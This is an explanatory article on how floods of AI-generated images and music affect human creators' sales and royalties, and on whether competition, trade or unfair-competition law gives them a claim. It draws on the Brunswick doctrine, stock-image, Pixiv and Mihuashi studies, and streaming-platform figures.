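# AI-Generated Content Flooding and Competition Law: Dumping, Predatory Pricing and Unfair Competition

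## What is content flooding, and when does the law treat a fall in the value of someone's work as harm?

Content flooding is the mass addition of AI-generated works to a market where people sell human-made works or seek attention for them. Generative AI, software that produces images, music or text from a short written instruction, has brought the marginal cost of such works (the cost of producing one more) close to zero. One person can now publish thousands of pictures in the time a photographer needs to produce a few. Human creators complain that their work earns less as a result. A fall in earnings is not by itself a legal wrong, because every new competitor takes some income from those already in the market and the law usually allows this.

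Robert Kneschke, an image producer in Berlin, sells through Adobe Stock, an online library that licenses ready-made pictures to designers, publishers and advertisers and pays contributors a royalty. In December 2022 Adobe announced that the library had begun accepting illustrations made with generative AI (Adobe, 2022). Under Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ*, contributors may now submit AI images, vectors and videos if they tick a box that labels them, and they earn royalties on them as they do on other content. Kneschke has kept a count of the AI images in the library. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports his observation that, as the number grew, new images sometimes waited more than two months for publication instead of days. He also saw photographers with years of accepted work have images rejected in bulk, usually on the ground that the collection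 already held similar content. In May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits. Adobe disputes Kneschke's figure for the share of AI images and says its submission policies help customers find distinctive work.

### Three ways to lose income

A flood can lower the price of a picture. Where a library charges the same for every work in its catalogue (uniform pricing), an uploader of AI images cannot undercut a photographer on individual pictures. The pressure comes from a general cut in the library's rates, or from customers who generate a picture themselves instead of licensing one. Such pressure predates AI. A former Getty employee, writing in The United Nations of Photography's *Stock Photography* (2026), dates the devaluation of stock photographs to the "royalty free" CDs of the 1990s, which let a client buy a disc once and use its images without limit.

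Earnings can also fall while prices stay the same, because buyers searching a larger catalogue find any one photographer's work less often. One designer complained on Reddit that AI pictures kept appearing on Adobe Stock even with the filter against them switched on, according to PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025). *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this loss of attention. A creator receives the fraction x / (s + g) of the attention a topic attracts, where x is the amount of content that creator supplies, s is the total from all human creators, and g is the amount from AI. Someone who supplies 1 unit out of 100 gets 1 percent of the attention, which falls to half a percent once AI adds another 100 units. In the paper's version of early AI adoption, AI content draws no extra attention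 to the topic, so the creator loses half of what they had. The amounts reflect quality as well as quantity, so a large number of poor pictures may count for little.

On subscription services, an AI track can reduce what other tracks earn even if people listen to them just as much. Many music services set aside a fixed share of revenue, the royalty pool, and divide it among works by their share of total plays, so each play of the AI track shrinks the other tracks' shares. Yao and colleagues mention that Universal Music Group made this complaint when it pulled its songs from TikTok in 2024. A photographer who earns a royalty on each licence does not face this problem.

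When works multiply faster than spending and attention, each work loses visibility or earnings. Economists and lawyers often call this "market dilution". It becomes "crowding out" when human creators sell less, produce less or give up.

### Tool provider, uploader and platform

Kneschke names the image generator Midjourney as a catalyst for the flood. Midjourney is a tool provider, a firm that sells the generator. The uploader is the person who publishes its output, and the platform is the service that distributes it, here Adobe Stock. These roles overlap. Adobe also sells a generator, Firefly. Adobe says it trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images and on openly licensed and public-domain content, and that it pays a bonus to contributors whose content it considered for training. Kneschke's Adobe Stock profile offers both AI images and photographs, so the injured photographer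 and the uploader can be the same person.

A creator's prospects depend on whom they sue. A single uploader has no market power and, under uniform pricing, sets no price, so a predatory pricing claim would fail. A deception claim might succeed if the uploader passes off a generated picture as a photograph. The tool provider may well have market power and may sell below cost, but it sells access to a generator, so its rivals are other AI firms. A photographer would have to explain how low prices in that market amount to a wrong in the market for pictures.

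The platform controls admission, ranking and price, so it is the natural target for a legal claim. But the photographer is one of its suppliers, and taking on more suppliers is not obviously anticompetitive. A platform can still choose what it admits. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, reports that the rival library iStock promises customers that people made every image in it, while encouraging those customers to alter the images with AI. Adobe requires uploaders to warrant that their content infringes nobody's rights, and warns that it may close the accounts of those who submit too many similar pictures. Those terms govern dealings between Adobe and the uploader, so they give no claim for lost sales to a photographer whose images appear further down the page.

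### Brunswick and the requirement of antitrust injury

Even if the photographer finds a suitable defendant and an antitrust violation, a private plaintiff in the United States must still show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that flows from reduced competition. The U.S. Supreme Court set this requirement in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977).

Bowling boomed in the United States in the late 1950s, and Brunswick, one of the two largest makers of bowling equipment, sold lanes and automatic pinsetters on credit. The boom ended in the early 1960s. By the end of 1964, more than a quarter of Brunswick's accounts were over 90 days late, and repossessed machines were hard to resell. So Brunswick began taking over bowling centers that had defaulted and running those it expected to bring in cash. It acquired 222 in the seven years before the trial, which made it by far the largest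 operator, although it held only 2 percent of all centers.

Three rival centers, in Colorado, New York and New Jersey, sued in 1966 under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. To prove the violation, they argued that a company of Brunswick's size could drive small competitors out of business. But they claimed damages on a different ground, that their own profits would have risen if Brunswick had let the failing centers close. The jury accepted this and awarded $2,358,030, which the trial judge tripled as the statute requires. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because of faulty jury instructions, but it approved the theory of damages.

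By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Brunswick no longer disputed that a jury could find the takeovers unlawful, or that the plaintiffs would have earned more without them. The Court still ruled unanimously for Brunswick. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that if the takeovers were unlawful, it was because they put a rich parent company into a market of small firms, and the plaintiffs' loss had nothing to do with that. They would have lost the same income if the failing centers had refinanced their debts or found a less wealthy buyer. They would have lost nothing if Brunswick had bought thriving centers, though that merger would have been at least as objectionable. The plaintiffs were seeking compensation for income they lost because competition had survived. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove injury "of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent", and repeated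 its older formula that those laws protect "competition, not competitors".

The same substitution applies to the photographer's claim. If the new pictures had come from a million newly trained human photographers instead of from generators, the photographer would have lost the same sales, and hardly anyone would see an antitrust problem. The loss fails the test to the extent that it comes from growth in supply alone. A loss would pass more easily if a platform and a tool provider had agreed to hide human work from buyers, because the photographer would then have lost sales through exclusion.

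The Court has since extended *Brunswick* in two cases. The three bowling centers could still seek an injunction, but in *Cargill v. Monfort* the U.S. Supreme Court (1986) required a threat of antitrust injury for injunctions too. *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. USA Petroleum Co.* (1990) applied the antitrust injury requirement to low prices set under an agreement that the law then treated as automatically illegal. The oil company ARCO encouraged its dealers to match the prices of discount petrol stations, gave them short-term discounts and cut their costs, for example by ending credit-card sales. A discounter lost business and sued. The Court held that the discounter had no claim for damages unless the prices were predatory, meaning below cost and aimed at driving out or disciplining rivals.

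These decisions apply to private plaintiffs. Government agencies do not have to show antitrust injury, but they must still prove a violation, and increasing supply is not a violation.

### Why the rule exists, and what it leaves out

Part of the reasoning is that the remedy should be tied to the wrong. If any loss that followed from an unlawful merger earned triple damages, recovery would depend on luck. Firms that had to compensate rivals for every sale they won by charging less would also be more reluctant to cut prices, and buyers would pay more as a result. The majority in *Atlantic Richfield* added that rivals would tend to sue over the very agreements that help customers, because a rival gains when a price agreement makes the defendant's product more expensive or worse, and loses when it makes the product a better bargain.

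Chapman's *Antitrust in the Age of AI* describes the consumer welfare standard as the basis of US enforcement since the late 1970s. In practice the standard focuses on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. It tolerates concentration that comes from efficiency as long as prices do not rise and quality and quantity do not fall. Crowding out alone does not count as harm under this standard. In research on an image market summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, human-made images became scarcer, but competition and quality rose and buyers preferred the AI images. Cluttered search does count as harm, since it makes the service worse for buyers. But because the clutter comes from more supply, *Brunswick* would still be an obstacle to the photographer's claim.

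The main objection is that this accounting leaves out later losses. Buyers gain now from plentiful pictures, but if photographers stop working, there will be less variety later and less new human work for generators to learn from. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models this worry using model collapse, the decline in a generator's quality when it trains on AI output. In the model, AI never lowers welfare if there is no collapse. On tasks that people would have done anyway, society gains the difference between the cost of human effort and the cost of using AI. If collapse is strong enough that people settle into a stable mixture of human work and AI use, welfare on those same tasks always falls.

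Other models reach different results, mostly because they make different assumptions. Yao and colleagues also assume that AI depends on human content, but find a stable equilibrium in which human creators and AI coexist. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), every creator gains because every creator can adopt the AI tools; the harm falls on those who cannot. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts that AI will capture the cheap end of the market and human creators will move into an expensive niche, with a temporary breakdown during the shift, when incomes fall faster than people can learn new skills. It also predicts worse matching between consumers and high-quality creators.

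So long-run harm is possible, but nobody can work out its size from a model. A court would want evidence that the supply of new human work had fallen and that buyers had lost more from this than they gained. Even that might not be enough, because the damage has to come through a loss of competition. Antitrust law accepts that low prices today can do damage later, which is why predatory pricing is unlawful, and a footnote in *Brunswick* allows a competitor to sue over it before being driven out of business. The dissent in *Atlantic Richfield* would have let a rival recover for unlawful pricing that harms competition in the long run, even if consumers gain in the meantime. But it still started from an unlawful agreement, which thousands of separate uploads are not.

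One reply is to change the standard. Chapman sets out an alternative, the competitive conditions standard, which also considers harm to people as producers, though such harm is harder to weigh than a price rise. Another reply is that copyright law already exists to promote variety. The Illusion of More's *AI Works Do Not "Compete" with Works of Authorship* argues that the purpose of copyright is to promote diverse expression and that competition is irrelevant. That may be right about copyright, but it offers little help to a photographer whose pictures nobody has copied.

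### What each body of law requires

Trade remedies let a country put extra duties on imports that foreign producers sell at less than normal value, usually the price in their home market, if those imports cause material injury to a domestic industry. Local producers' losses count directly under these rules, unlike in antitrust law. Liability under antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, depends on whether an agreement, a merger or a powerful firm's conduct has damaged competition. Unfair competition law covers dishonest or improper business conduct, such as deception, imitation or free-riding on another's work, and it often applies to firms without market power. Copyright infringement depends on whether someone copied a protected work without permission and without a legal exception. US courts that apply the fair use exception also weigh the effect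 on the market for the work, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a pre-publication report on AI training, considers whether market dilution should be part of that assessment. Conduct that complies with one body of law may still violate another. Stout (2026), for example, quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's view that conduct consistent with copyright law may still violate section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition.

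## What happened to human artists when image platforms admitted AI work?

Whichever law creators rely on, they need evidence that AI work reduced their sales. Falling royalties alone don't prove this, since customers may have cut their budgets or more photographers may have joined the library. For images, the most useful evidence comes from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), which studies a large stock-image marketplace that allowed AI images in some parts of its catalogue but not in others.

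### One marketplace, two sets of rules

The marketplace holds almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, all at the same price. The artist gets 33 percent of the net price, so on a $30 plan with ten pictures, each picture used earns the artist about $1 a month. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and it applied the policy six months later. It kept AI images out of its "editorial" content, which covers news pictures and pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam do not name the marketplace, but its rules resemble those of Adobe Stock, which has enforced guidelines for tagging AI images since December 2022, according to the sales-tracking service Stock Performer.

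Goldberg and Lam divided part of the catalogue into 1,841 small markets, each made up of the pictures that a search term such as "road rage" brings up. Together the markets contain about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. In 395 of them the search term is a brand name, so AI images stayed out. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Goldberg and Lam measured how much each group of markets changed after the announcement, then subtracted the change in the brand markets from the change in the others. If uploads rose by 50 percent for tennis balls and by 10 percent for Starbucks, they would attribute the difference to AI, because a recession or a new search engine would have affected both.

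This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI. They mostly did before December 2022, but they differ in other ways. In an average month, 82 percent of new pictures in the brand markets sold, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. Buyers or artists who moved from one group to the other would also distort the result. To check for this, Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the open markets, and found largely the same results.

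Uniform pricing makes the study easier to interpret because price cuts cannot be confused with the effect of AI. The study depends more on accurate AI labels than on uniform pricing. Staff and software check uploads, and the marketplace suspends artists who lie about using AI and removes all their images. Artists also gain little by lying, since AI images and photographs cost the same. Some unlabelled AI images probably still get through. A contributor to Adobe's forum complained in *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025), or "AI images without labels", that many sellers do not label theirs and get away with it. Unlabelled AI images count as human work in this kind of data, so the study may understate how far human work fell.

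### Human artists lost sales while the market grew

Goldberg presented revised estimates at Northwestern University in May 2026, and the abstract is in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The new estimates are in the same direction as the 2025 ones but differ in size. All figures below compare markets open to AI images with the brand markets.

| Change after AI images arrived | 2025 paper, introduction | 2025 paper, converted from its coefficients | 2026 abstract |
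|---|---|---|---|
| Images published | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Human-made images published | no percentage | −20% | −15% |
| Artists publishing human-made images | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | no percentage | −32% | −28% |

The middle column corrects an error in the 2025 paper's introduction, which gives the rise in the number of images as 78 percent, based on a coefficient of 0.786. Because the regressions use logarithms, that coefficient means the number grew by a factor of e^0.786, or 2.19. This is a rise of 119 percent, as Goldberg and Lam calculate later in the paper. The same conversion changes the 39 percent rise in sales to 48 percent.

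The abstract does not explain why the estimates changed. The estimated growth in artists roughly halved, while the estimated growth in sales rose from 48 to 82 percent, so the finding that both grew is more reliable than the size of either increase.

The fall in sales of human-made pictures is the most robust result. The data show whether a picture has ever sold, but not when or how often, and the 2025 paper assumes that any sale happens in the month of publication. When Goldberg and Lam also tried spreading the sales over later months, in line with the delays in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 percent, but sales of human-made pictures still fell by 34 percent.

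Human sales could have fallen because artists uploaded fewer pictures, so Goldberg and Lam also measured the share of new pictures that sold, which averaged about 34 percent. That share fell by about 5 percentage points overall and by nearly 6 points for human-made pictures, even though their quality had not declined. The most likely explanation is that buyers chose AI images instead.

Some artists cut back before AI images arrived in large numbers. Uploads fell by about 11 percent in the six months after the announcement because artists uploaded less human-made work. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* summarises a study of two art platforms in which creators became less active after one added an AI generator and more active after the other banned AI art. Some of the apparent crowding out may therefore come from artists protesting against a platform's policy or acting on a guess about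 the future. A photographer who left for either reason would struggle to show lost sales in court.

### What buyers gained

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a model on pictures from before the rule change to predict, from an image and its tags, whether it would sell, and they counted pictures with a better predicted chance as better. In the 2025 paper, the average score of new pictures rose by less than half a point from about 49, while the 2026 abstract gives a rise of 10 percent overall and 2 percent for human-made work. The rise in the quality of human-made work suggests that weaker artists left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. But the human-made pictures that people bought were no better than before, which Goldberg and Lam take to mean that the mass of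 AI images made good human work harder to find.

In 2025 they reported that AI images added variety, because many looked unlike anything already in their market. The 2026 abstract adds that AI images cluster heavily, which may limit their value to buyers, and that human artists have responded by moving into niches. This weakens the case that added variety makes up for the flood's harm, although buyers still bought more pictures overall.

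### Where human artists held on

Human-made uploads fell less in markets for pictures of people than in other markets, by 17 percent against 23 percent, even though total uploads grew faster there, by about 145 percent against about 87 percent. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and a generated face may resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gives photographers a way to set their work apart. That is plausible, but the study has no comparable market without the rule to test it against. However, for the photographers who stayed, the share of new pictures that sold fell more in markets for people, by about 7 percentage points against 4 elsewhere.

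According to the 2025 abstract, small niche markets are particularly at risk, but the detailed results are mixed. AI entered small markets faster, with uploads rising by about 160 percent in markets with fewer than about 374 images, compared with 85 percent in larger ones. But human-made uploads fell by 13 percent in small markets and 25 percent in large ones, and sales of human-made images fell by 23 percent in small markets and 38 percent in large ones. Only the chance of selling a new human-made image fell more in small markets, by 7 points compared with 4.

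The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares, and it reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. The index hardly changed across all sellers, but among sellers of human-made pictures it rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400. That would take it past 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines. A plaintiff could argue that buyers who want human-made pictures have fewer sellers to choose from. This argument works only if human-made pictures form a separate market, but Goldberg and Lam's main finding is that buyers readily take AI images instead.

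### Lost attention on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Viewing is free, and artists use the site to win subscribers, commissions and book buyers, so they lose attention first and income later. On 3 October 2022 the US company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI was producing 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's hair or clothes the same from one panel to the next.

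Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used that gap in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* to compare illustrators with comic artists, much like the comparison between open and brand markets. Their data covered 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 and about 735,000 artists who had joined before the launch. After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer posts a month relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3 percent for illustrators who mostly posted with links to shops or paid subscriptions, and 9.4 percent for the rest.

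The most prolific 1 percent of artists reduced their posting most, by about 15 percent, while the less productive half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that generators help less experienced artists with sketches and details. This difference between groups helps explain why earlier studies, which followed prominent photographers and digital artists, found larger falls of 21 to 38 percent.

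Attention fell further than output. Users bookmark illustrations to save them to their own collections, and the number of bookmarks an illustration received each month dropped by 28.5 to 32.4 percent relative to comics. Individual AI illustrations were less popular than human ones, drawing about 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, against 75. But there were many of them, because newcomers who relied on AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators posted fewer than two. Fewer than half a percent of established artists switched to mostly AI work, so the people who flooded Pixiv were mostly not the ones who lost attention.

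Kim and colleagues also checked whether artists lost more where AI competed with them more directly. Much of Pixiv is fan art, so they compared the number of AI posts for each franchise with the number of posts it had before the launch. Artists who drew characters from the game *Genshin Impact* faced far more AI work than those who drew characters from *Demon Slayer*. Bookmarks fell more for franchises with more AI posts, and the statistical link is strong. The link with uploads is weaker (p = 0.075), so the evidence that direct competition makes artists post less is only suggestive. The most exposed illustrators also changed what they drew, avoiding tags common on AI posts and spreading their work over more franchises.

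Comic artists are an imperfect comparison group. The comparison overstates the loss if viewers moved from illustrations to comics, and understates it if AI also took some attention from comics. The data cover only the six months after the launch and miss artists who use AI for a sketch and draw the rest by hand.

### Mihuashi, where prices could move

Neither of these studies can show how AI affects picture prices, since the marketplace fixes its prices and Pixiv shows pictures for free. Some early evidence comes from Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers post orders with a budget and choose an artist. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines orders there before and after 6 October 2022, when hackers stole NovelAI's image generator and released it for anyone to run for free. Few people in China had been able to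 use such tools until then. The generator could draw anime characters but little else, so the paper compares weekly orders for full-length anime characters with orders for wallpapers, from January 2022 to February 2023.

The study reports that prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because a 64 percent price cut with 121 percent more orders would lower revenue by about a fifth. The error again comes from reading logarithms as percentages. When converted, the coefficients mean that prices fell by about 47 percent, orders rose by about 235 percent and revenue rose by about 76 percent. Artists took in more money overall but about half as much per order. Whether they were better off depends on how long each order took, which the study does not measure. Most of the growth came from customers who wanted a picture for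 personal use, and the price of commercial orders fell far less.

The paper concludes that everyone gained and notes that artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the orders after it. But those artists could use the generator too, so the figure does not show that people who drew by hand kept their customers. The study compares only one category exposed to AI with one other, so another change in either category could explain the result, and the very small standard errors mean little. It measures price as the low end of the range that customers offered. The data end less than five months after the leak, and generators have improved a lot since then.

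### How much of a library is AI?

By Robert Kneschke's count, Adobe Stock held 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, or 2.5 percent of its portfolio, PetaPixel reports. By April 2025 he counted 313 million AI images and 342 million others, an AI share of just under 48 percent. The library accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. Adobe disputes the percentage but gave PetaPixel no figure of its own. Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* (2026) gives a total of nearly 1 billion items in 2026, but that includes audio, templates and 3D models and does not separate out AI work. The share of AI images in a library can also differ from their share of its sales. In Goldberg and Lam's sample, 73 percent of all pictures had never sold.

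Adobe has tightened its admission rules as its library has grown. Adobe (2024) announced stricter moderation of submissions that use artists' names or refer to another artist's style. Adobe also limits weekly submissions and caps the amount of content waiting for review, according to a notice on Adobe Community. The limits depend on a contributor's past acceptance rate and sales, among other things, so they favour established sellers whether or not they use AI. Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023 and changed how viewers can filter out AI work.

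Kim and colleagues also suggest separate pages for human art, so that viewers looking for it do not switch to AI work. A photographer who dislikes one image library's rules can sell through another, but there are fewer to choose from if large libraries merge, as Getty Images and Shutterstock agreed to do in January 2025.

### Incomes and customers who leave

None of these studies measures what an artist earned in a year. By the 2026 estimates, sales of human-made pictures fell by 28 percent and the number of artists making them fell by 29 percent, so the average artist who stayed may have sold about as much as before. That average excludes the people who lost most, as well as artists who started using AI generators, who are no longer counted as human artists but may earn more than they did. Kim and colleagues, who studied Pixiv, could not see what artists earned there or on other sites.

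The studies also omit training payments. Adobe paid its 2026 Firefly training bonus on 17 September. The amount depends partly on how many licences a contributor's work sold over the previous year, so a photographer who loses sales to AI images can also expect a smaller bonus.

*The Silent Collapse*, a report by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, cites a Society of Authors survey. In it, 26 percent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI by early 2024, and 37 percent said they had earned less because of it. The illustrators judged the cause themselves, and CEPIC's members have an interest in the findings.

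The stock-image study also does not account for customers who stop using the library. If a company cancels its subscription and generates its own pictures, sales fall in both the open markets and the brand markets, and the loss drops out when the study compares the two. Sales in the open markets can therefore be 82 percent higher relative to the brand markets while the library's total sales fall. Goldberg and Lam thought customers were less likely to leave in their setting, because buyers pay a library for reputable sources and clear rights.

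According to MarketBeat, Adobe acknowledged on its earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 that its standalone stock business, worth about $450 million, was declining faster than expected, while recurring revenue from Firefly, its generative AI product, passed $250 million. If customers are moving from stock images to Firefly, photographers are also losing sales to the firms that sell generators, and a library cannot win those sales back by labelling or limiting AI uploads.

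## What do music platforms' figures show about royalties?

Musicians paid from a royalty pool can lose money to AI songs without losing any plays. Several services now publish figures on AI music that can be used to roughly estimate the loss.

### How a royalty pool pays out

A streaming service collects subscription fees and advertising income, keeps part of the money and puts the rest into the pool. Spotify, the largest such service, keeps about 30 percent, according to hi-tech.ua's *Spotify paid musicians $11 billion in royalties in 2025*, so €143 of revenue produces a pool of about €100. The service then pays rights holders, mostly labels, distributors and music publishers, in proportion to plays, as Knauth (2026), in *Kampf gegen KI-Songflut* ("Fight against the flood of AI songs"), explains. What a performer receives from a label depends on their contract. For human-made tracks taken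 together, the sum is:

human payout = pool × human plays ÷ all paid plays

This formula does not include the number of uploads. If someone adds a million AI songs and nobody plays them, human tracks still receive the same money. A song takes money from the pool only when a person or a bot plays it and the service pays for that play. Most AI songs uploaded to Deezer, a French streaming service, are never played, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

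Uploads can still affect royalties indirectly. Each new song is another chance to land on a popular playlist. A large stock of songs also helps with streaming fraud, in which bots or fake accounts play tracks to collect royalties, because millions of fake plays are harder to notice when they are spread over thousands of songs than when they all go to one.

Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays, which makes it harder to profit from spreading bot plays over many tracks. A million bot plays spread over 2,000 songs come to 500 each and earn nothing. Spotify reports that likely AI tracks miss the threshold ten times as often as others, according to Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* ("Spotify banishes 50 million AI tracks from recommendations this year"). The data company Luminate found that 88 percent of tracks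 had 1,000 plays or fewer in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. Spotify therefore cannot be comparing AI tracks with all other tracks, since ten times that rate would exceed 100 percent. Perhaps it compared them with tracks by established artists.

### Deezer's count

Deezer has run its own detector for AI music since January 2025 and publishes the results. The results cover only songs generated entirely by a tool such as Suno or Udio.

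| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 90,000 or more |

The 2025 figures come from Deezer, Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The January 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The Next Web took the June figures, which Deezer announced in July, to mean that AI music made up more than half of uploads over the whole month, but the notes to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) give that share only for peak days.

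The last column is calculated from the two before it. If 10,000 AI tracks are 10 percent of uploads, the other 90 percent are 90,000 tracks. While AI uploads grew ninefold, other uploads stayed between about 90,000 and 95,000 a day. On the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, by contrast, human uploads fell. The Deezer comparison is much weaker evidence, because Deezer has no section closed to AI for comparison and human uploads might have grown without AI. The other uploads also include songs made with some help from AI and any AI songs that the detector missed.

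AI songs make up a far smaller share of listening, between 1 and 3 percent of plays. In 2025 Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those plays fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. It excludes all fraudulent plays from its royalty calculations, whether or not the song is AI-generated.

AI songs account for a minority of fraudulent plays, but a large share relative to how often they are played. At the top of the range, they made up 3 percent of all plays, and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, which comes to about 2.6 percent of all plays. Since 8 percent of all plays were fraudulent, at least two thirds of the fraud that Deezer found involved other music.

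### What a €100 pool pays

Suppose a service has a royalty pool of €100 and counts 10,000 plays in a month. Human tracks have 9,700 plays and AI tracks have 300, or 3 percent, which is Deezer's upper figure. If the service pays for every play, each earns one cent, so human tracks receive €97 and AI tracks €3.

If the service removes 85 percent of the AI plays as fraudulent, it takes out 255 plays and leaves 45. It then divides the same €100 pool among 9,745 plays, so each play earns slightly more. Human tracks receive 100 × 9,700 ÷ 9,745, or about €99.54, and their loss shrinks from €3 to about 46 cents.

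The example leaves out fraud on human tracks. If the service also removes enough fraudulent plays of human tracks to bring total fraud to 8 percent, human tracks receive €99.51, so the result hardly changes. Deezer also calculates payouts under its own remuneration model, so the example gives only the rough size of the loss.

The loss depends on the AI share of plays, a, and the fraction of AI plays that the service removes, d. Out of a pool of €100, human tracks lose 100 × a(1 − d) ÷ (1 − ad):

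| AI share of all plays | No AI plays removed | Half removed | 85% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €0.50 | €0.25 | €0.08 |
| 3% | €3.00 | €1.52 | €0.46 |
| 10% | €10.00 | €5.26 | €1.64 |
| 30% | €30.00 | €17.65 | €6.04 |
| 50% | €50.00 | €33.33 | €13.04 |

At AI songs' current share of plays, human tracks lose little even if the service removes nothing. The loss would be large only if AI songs took a large share of plays, and in that case the right-hand column probably understates it. If AI songs reached 30 percent of plays because millions of people enjoyed them, a fraud filter would remove few of those plays, and the loss would be close to €30.

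Even a small share of plays can be worth a lot of money. Spotify paid out $11 billion in 2025. It has not published the AI share of its plays, but if that share were 3 percent and Spotify paid royalties on all of those plays, AI tracks would receive about $330 million a year. If 85 percent of the AI plays were removed, they would receive about $51 million.

### What other services report

Apple Music's figures are close to Deezer's. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that in April 2026 the service's head, Oliver Schusser, said more than a third of the tracks it received were "100% AI" but that they made up less than 0.5 percent of listening. Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter* reports that an open letter from Apple in May put the share at "significantly less than 1%" of plays. On Deezer, non-fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up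 between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all plays. Fully AI music therefore seems to account for less than one in 200 plays by genuine listeners on both services, although Apple may have counted some fraudulent plays in its figure.

Apple also found and refused to pay for about 2 billion fraudulent plays in 2025, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*. Some were plays of human-made songs, so the figure cannot be used in the formula as the number of AI plays.

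Spotify's figures are larger but less useful, because they count tracks and so don't show how the royalty pool is shared. In October 2026 the company announced that it had kept more than 50 million spam and low-quality tracks out of its recommendations that year and removed more than 75 million tracks from the service. Knauth, reporting for the German news agency dpa, treats the 75 million as removals in 2026. Mercer (2026), in *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, points out that Spotify gave no period for those removals and had already reported 75 million for the year to September 2025. Spotify's head of marketing and policy, Sam Duboff, has called engagement with fully AI tracks "minimal", according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*.

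The exception is YouTube, which in December 2026 stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated songs from its subscription income and described AI music as "pulling money away from human artists" (Constantin, 2026). A platform has little reason to exaggerate a problem on its own service, so this is useful evidence that some loss occurs, though not of how large it was.

### How far can one company's detector be trusted?

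Most of these calculations depend on Deezer's detector, which looks for traces of AI generation in the sound that people usually cannot hear. Deezer puts the detector's accuracy at 99.8 percent. The company expects it to miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, that would mean about 180 missed AI tracks and fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

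Deezer has a commercial interest in these numbers, since it has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026. Its upload figures still look about right, because other services report similar ones. Apple used a detector it built itself, and Tidal, another streaming service, put the AI share of its uploads over three months at more than 43 percent.

The share of plays is harder to trust, because a few popular songs can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. The 2 in 1,000 AI tracks that Deezer misses might be among the most played. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a leaked report in which one of the three major record companies found AI tracks with millions of plays that were not labelled as AI on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The record company rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling,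 but Deezer acknowledged that songs can get past its detector if uploaders use tools to remove the traces of AI generation.

If undetected AI songs took another 3 percent of plays and Deezer paid royalties on all of them, human tracks would receive €96.46 of every €100 instead of €99.54. Most of the loss would come from these undetected songs, which statistics on AI music don't count.

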